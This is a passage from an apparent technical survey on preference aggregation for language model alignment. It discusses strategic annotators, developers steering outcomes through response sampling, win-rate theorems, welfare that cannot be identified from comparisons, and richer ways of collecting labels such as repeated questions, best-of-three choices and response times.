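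The most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per annotator. With k annotators, the bound on lost reward has two main terms, √(d/k) and k√(d/n), and the second also depends on how well the labels cover the best policy. Doubling the number of annotators while keeping the second term constant requires four times as many labels from each annotator, or eight times as many in total. This scaling suits a small panel of experts better than a large crowd whose members each label a few pairs.

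The guarantee against lying also requires the policy to be able to set each feature's average level independently, which language models often can't do because an answer can't be both very short and exhaustive. The guarantee about reward has a more basic problem. When preferences are lopsided, the median weight doesn't approach the average as the number of annotators grows, contrary to what Kleine Buening and colleagues argue. In the earlier health-advice example, where H helps most people slightly and badly harms a few, the median favors H and the average favors S, however many people take part.

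Other proposals change the incentives or limit the damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe several papers from 2024 that design payments to make honesty worthwhile, an approach they consider often impractical. Hao and Duan's 2024 method collects feedback in sequence and adjusts each annotator's weight to reward accuracy. This suits questions with a correct answer, but a weight based on accuracy has no obvious meaning when annotators disagree about values. Other researchers assume that an adversary has corrupted some fraction of the data and try to learn a good policy anyway, without considering the adversary's goals.

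### Whoever selects the responses

A developer can produce the same result as a group of liars while every label stays honest. The share of annotators who must bury B for A to win is

x > 0.4 − 0.1/μ(C).

At μ(C) = 1/3 this gives the threshold of 10%. If the developer reduces C's share of the opponent's responses to just under a quarter, A wins without any lies. If the developer raises it to one half, more than 20% of annotators would have to lie for A to win. Whoever controls μ therefore partly controls the outcome. Duplicate responses can shift μ by accident, but someone who knows the preferences can also shift it on purpose.

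No choice of μ makes C the winner if annotators label honestly, whereas C can win if annotators on both sides lie. But selecting responses is harder to detect than lying, because asking the annotators again would only confirm their labels. An auditor would need to know which responses the developer generated and which they discarded.

### Who has a reason to lie?

These results show that an incentive exists but don't measure how often people act on it. Paid annotators probably have the weakest motive. They may never use the finished model, and burying B means contradicting 90% of their colleagues on B against C, which could look like poor work to an employer who checks agreement. Haste seems a more likely problem. If it makes 20% of the labels on every pair random, all the win rates move toward one half by the same proportion and B still wins. The main risk is that one person supplies too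 many of the labels, because a single supporter of A who provides more than a tenth of those comparing B with C could change the winner alone.

Volunteers and ordinary users have more reason to care about the result, especially on political questions or product recommendations. But most have little individual influence and don't know which responses are competing. Isolated volunteers therefore seem more likely to vote for whatever they like than to carefully bury a competing response.

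Organized users are the most plausible source of manipulation. A group can identify the rival, tell its members which labels to flip, and keep the number of liars in the safe range. It can also create accounts to add to the original 100 annotators. Putting A ahead takes eleven new accounts if they honestly rank A over B over C, but only six if they falsely rank B last. Checking identities and limiting labels per person would make this harder, but neither would stop real people from coordinating.

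A developer could test directly for burying by asking A's supporters to compare B with C twice, once when they know A is a possible response and once when they know it isn't. Their honest preference between B and C should be the same both times.

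## Is win rate all that preference data can identify?

Even when labels are honest, a developer must still decide what to compute from them. Zhang and Ranganath prove that any evaluation that respects both people's preferences and how often each response occurs must be a form of win rate. They conclude that win rate is the only evaluation that can matter when preference data are all a developer has. On that view, the data can't supply what is needed to address the earlier complaints about severity, variety and worst cases. The theorem is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on its premises.

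### The premises

An evaluation depends on the prompts, the model's responses, the opponent's responses, and the probability that annotators prefer one response to another. The developer chooses the first three, so only the preference probabilities come from annotators. Zhang and Ranganath call an evaluation "grounded" if it meets two conditions:

- Preference-consistency: if there is one prompt, the model always answers y and the opponent always answers y', the score is h(p(y ≻ y')), where h is a strictly increasing function.
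- Prevalence-consistency: the score of a mixture is the weighted average of the scores of its parts. This applies separately to mixtures of models, of prompts and of opponents.

The first condition rules out evaluations on which a model could score well by always giving the response people like less. The second requires the evaluation to weight responses by how often the model gives them. Accuracy at ranking a fixed set of recorded pairs fails the second condition, because the model may almost never produce those responses.

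The theorem is that an evaluation is grounded if and only if it is the average of h(p(y ≻ y')) over the prompts, the model's responses and the opponent's responses. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the average is the ordinary win rate.

### The proof

Suppose a model answers A or B with equal probability, and its opponent answers B or C with equal probability.

1. Averaging over responses makes the model's score half the score of a model that always answers A plus half the score of one that always answers B.
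2. Averaging over opponents splits each half again. This leaves four contests with a weight of ¼ each: A against B, A against C, B against B, and B against C.
3. Preference-consistency gives the score of each contest, so the total is ¼ [h(0.6) + h(0.6) + h(0.5) + h(0.9)].

With the ordinary win rate, the total is 0.65. If there are several prompts, the proof separates them first. The same steps work for any finite number of responses, which covers the case where responses have a maximum length. Conversely, any average of h(p) meets both conditions.

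The proof is short because nearly all of it follows from prevalence-consistency, which makes the score linear in each of the three distributions. A linear function is fully determined by its values on single contests, so anyone who accepts linearity has already accepted that the score is some kind of average.

### What linearity excludes

As noted earlier, a mixture can never score higher than its best part, because the score is linear over responses. Suppose people like two stories equally. A model that always tells the first story gets the same score as one that alternates between them, although someone who asks twice would probably want two different stories. Zhang and Ranganath defend the linearity condition by arguing that an evaluation should reflect how often the model gives each response. But a measure of variety also depends on those frequencies, just not linearly, so their argument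 supports a weaker condition than the one they use.

A developer could restore variety by asking annotators to compare batches of answers. If each batch counts as one response, the win rate over batches is grounded, but it isn't linear in the model's original probabilities, because a model that answers independently produces the batch (y, y') with probability π(y)π(y'). This approach also requires new data, since comparisons of single answers don't show how much people value variety.

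The KL penalty isn't linear either, so the full objective that IPO maximizes is not a grounded evaluation. Zhang and Ranganath treat the penalty as protection against overfitting to estimated preferences. That view is consistent with the theorem, but under it, any variety the penalty preserves has no value in itself.

Linearity over prompts excludes worst-case measures. Suppose the models and the reference policy each have one fixed response per prompt. One model wins 90% of comparisons on 99 prompts in 100 and 1% on the last, while another wins 80% on every prompt. The first has a higher win rate, 89%, but the second does far better on its worst prompt. A different h, such as h(p) = −1/p, can favor the second model. But if only one prompt in 1,000 is bad, the first model scores higher under this h too. A worst-case measure would still favor the second, however rare the bad prompt was.

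The win rate against the strongest possible opponent, which the equilibrium policy maximizes, is also not a grounded evaluation, because it is not linear over responses. In the symmetric cycle with two-thirds majorities, each response wins only a third of the time against the one that beats it. An even mix of all three wins half the time against every opponent, so it scores higher than any single response. A linear measure could not score the mix above all of its parts. Zhang and Ranganath's framework does include games with an adapting opponent, because each side maximizes a win rate against the other's current policy.

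Preference-consistency also excludes the step function and the Copeland rule, because h must be strictly increasing. This matters little in practice, since a steep enough S-shaped h can approximate the step function as closely as a developer likes.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem fixes neither h nor μ. In the three-response example, A's score minus B's is

μ(A)[h(0.5) − h(0.4)] + μ(B)[h(0.6) − h(0.5)] − μ(C)[h(0.9) − h(0.6)].

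All three brackets are positive. If the opponent gives all three responses, an h that rises mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 ranks A first, and one that rises mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 ranks B first. Changing how often the opponent answers C can also reverse the order, even with h fixed. Both orders are equally justified. However, the theorem guarantees that C never comes first, because A has a higher preference probability than C against every response.

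As explained earlier, neither choice affects the best response under Bradley–Terry, but survey data give some idea of how often real disagreements make μ matter. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated the utilities of political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions and calculated each answer's win rate. Changing the sampling distribution could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the probability away from a uniform distribution was enough to change the ranking. The results suggest that μ usually doesn't matter but can't safely be ignored, although they come from fixed survey options rather than chatbot responses and assume a particular model of choice.

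### The preference table contains more than win rates

A quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine its value. Unlimited comparisons of every pair would determine every preference probability, so anything a developer can calculate from those probabilities is identifiable. Calling win rate "the only grounded evaluation" is therefore a much narrower claim than calling it "the only identifiable quantity".

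The table determines whether there is a Condorcet winner, whether majorities form a cycle, and what the maximal lottery is. Halpern and colleagues note that a linear program can compute this lottery for a finite set of responses. In a cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. In the earlier cycle with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, x beats y by 30 points, y beats z by 50, and z beats x by 20, which gives the equilibrium shares reported there.

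In one sense, win rates contain all of this. The win rate against an opponent that always answers y' is p(y ≻ y'), so the win rates against every such opponent make up the whole table. Averaging over a single μ loses information.

Averaging does make estimation easier. With 1,000 responses, 50,000 random comparisons would include each response about 100 times, enough to estimate its win rate with a standard error of at most 0.05. Comparing every pair even once would take 499,500 comparisons. A developer with limited data may therefore have a good statistical reason to settle for the win rate, though a preference model that generalizes across responses would weaken that reason.

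The table also leaves out some facts about rankings. These two populations produce exactly the same preference probabilities:

| Ranking | Original population | Alternative population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 60% | 50% |
| B, C, A | 30% | 30% |
| C, B, A | 10% | 0% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 10% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 10% |

In the original population, 60% rank A first and nobody ranks B last. In the alternative, 50% rank A first and 10% rank B last. A developer who wants to match people's first choices therefore can't determine from pairwise shares alone how often to give each response.

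### The same preferences, different welfare

Average utility, or welfare, is harder still to recover. Suppose a person chooses x over y with probability F(d), where d is how much more utility x gives them than y and F is the link function. Comparisons identify the average of F(d) across people, but the difference in welfare between x and y is the average of d.

With a logistic link, here are two populations that both prefer x to y 60% of the time:

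- Everyone gains 0.41 units of utility from x.
- 68% gain 2 units from x, and 32% lose 6.

x raises average utility by 0.41 in the first population and lowers it by 0.56 in the second. No amount of anonymous comparison data on this pair can distinguish the two populations.

The same problem arises with any link F that isn't a straight line. If two people have different gaps, the average of F(d) over them generally differs from F at their average gap. A population whose members all have some other gap produces the same average choice, so the two populations have the same preference probability but different welfare. Shirali and colleagues prove that the ranking by average utility can't be learned from anonymous comparisons for any continuous choice model, given at least two responses and two types of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version for people who always choose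 what they prefer, and Procaccia and colleagues had proved one for Bradley–Terry choices.

Halpern and colleagues make an exception for a linear link. Suppose utility gaps lie between −1 and 1, and F(d) = ½ + d/2. Then p(x ≻ y) is ½ plus half the difference in average utility, so ranking responses by win rate against any opponent gives the same order as ranking them by welfare. The gaps must be bounded because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. A linear link also implies that margins above one half add up, which can be tested. In the three-response example, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, so the margins are 0.1 and 0.4, and A would have to beat C every time. A beats C only 60% of the time, which rules out a linear link for those annotators.

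Sriraman and Block question whether a true numerical reward exists if comparisons are the only evidence for it, which is partly why they prefer win rate. This is a good argument against treating a fitted reward as a measurement of welfare, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. In the earlier health-advice case, the dangerous response would make some people ill whether or not any label recorded how ill they became.

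Other welfare criteria need even more information. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities, possibly plus a constant, always gives a definite ranking from choice data. Choices depend on differences in utility, so adding the same amount to all of one person's utilities has no observable effect. Suppose one person values x at 4 and y at 1, and another values x at 0 and y at 2. Maximizing the utility of the worse-off person favors y. If we add 5 to both of the second person's utilities, their choices stay the same, but this criterion then favors x. The average favors x in both cases.

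### Asking the same person twice

These limits apply to anonymous data with one comparison per person. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) study what a developer can learn by changing how annotators respond. A 60% preference can come from inconsistent choices or firm disagreement, as described earlier, or from people who have no preference and pick at random because the interface requires an answer.

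| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their own earlier answer | Would decline to choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A, 80% have no preference | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between the first two columns measures lasting disagreement between people. But repeated questions aren't always enough. If half the population picks A 80% of the time and the other half picks it 40% of the time, the first two columns are the same as in the last row. Letting people decline to choose separates these two cases. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting the extra labels on a small part of the dataset, but tested this only on synthetic data built from their proofs. Their method also assumes that a person's two answers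 are related only through that person's lasting preferences. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, random choices would look like firm ones.

Even without this problem, repeated answers measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong.

### Two different comparisons per person

Linking two comparisons by the same person can reveal more. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response, and that each person's weight vector has length one. They also assume that, for any direction in the feature space, the developer can find two responses that differ in that direction.

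Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. For example, if the direction of each comparison is chosen at random and recorded so that it points toward the response the person chose, the average of these directions is proportional to the population's average weights. Those weights determine the average utility of every response.

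This is consistent with the result on welfare because the assumption about length supplies the missing information. Someone who barely cares about one difference between responses must care more about others, and we can identify those from comparisons on other prompts. The assumption also means that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. If one person has more at stake in everything, we can't tell from the comparisons.

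Even in this model, one comparison per person doesn't reveal how widely people's utilities vary. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite, they split evenly on every question, but so does a population whose weights point equally in all directions. Two comparisons per person can distinguish these populations. If the questions are about two features at right angles, and the opposed groups' weights lie midway between them, everyone in those groups answers yes to both or no to both, while half the people in the evenly spread population give mixed answers.

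Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights. A developer could then penalize responses that divide people, or choose a set of responses so that most people like at least one. One comparison per person is enough if people answer only when their preference is strong. Many datasets already record whether a preference is strong or weak, so this information may be easier to collect than a second comparison.

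Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to improve DPO. The labels let them estimate how much utility gaps vary between people, which they use to correct the predicted preference probability. The correction is approximate and can be poor when people differ greatly. In the population where 68% gain 2 units from x and 32% lose 6, the true share preferring x is 60%. Ordinary DPO's formula predicts 36% when given the true average gap, and the corrected formula predicts 80%.

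If every type of person labels each pair, training only on the unanimous labels recovers the average utility gap exactly. Suppose three equally common types have utility gaps between x and y of 1.5, 1.5 and −6, so that x has an average utility 1 lower than y. With logistic choices, x wins 55% of individual comparisons, but when all three types agree, they choose y 95% of the time. The odds of a unanimous choice are the product of the three individual odds, so their logarithm is the sum of the three utility gaps, which is three times the average.

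One drawback is that the three types agree in only 3.5% of cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent loss of this kind that trains the policy directly must discard every disagreement. In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types who preferred different lengths, the method raised agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% for trained policies and from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models. The researchers had to keep sampling labels until the types agreed. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results would use all the data but require more training and storage.

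### Best-of-three choices and response times

Asking people to choose the best of three responses can show which responses appeal to the same people. Suppose every pair among x, y and z splits 50–50. If people's tastes for the three are independent, each response is the favorite of a third of the population. If x and y are two versions of the same joke, half the population may prefer z to both, leaving a quarter for each version. This vote-splitting can mislead an ordinary reward model, but here it helps show that x and y appeal to the same people. A developer who can show two responses should then include z and only one version of the joke. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in its model, best-of-three choices can identify such correlations and pairwise comparisons can't. It also gives an efficient method for estimating them.

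Response times could add information without extra questions. In the drift-diffusion model, a common account of decision-making, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. Evidence accumulates faster when the difference in utility is larger, so the decision takes less time. For example, with suitable units, a population in which everyone slightly prefers x might choose it 60% of the time and take an average of 0.99 seconds. A population split 60 to 40 between strong opposing preferences would choose x at the same rate but take an average of 0.20 seconds.

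*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses this model to recover the average preference of a mixed population from anonymous labels. The method doesn't need to know the decision threshold, but it assumes that everyone has the same one. A cautious annotator with a higher threshold would seem to have weaker preferences than they do. Response times also include the time spent reading the two answers, which can be much longer than the decision itself. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, and if they did, annotators could gain influence by answering faster.
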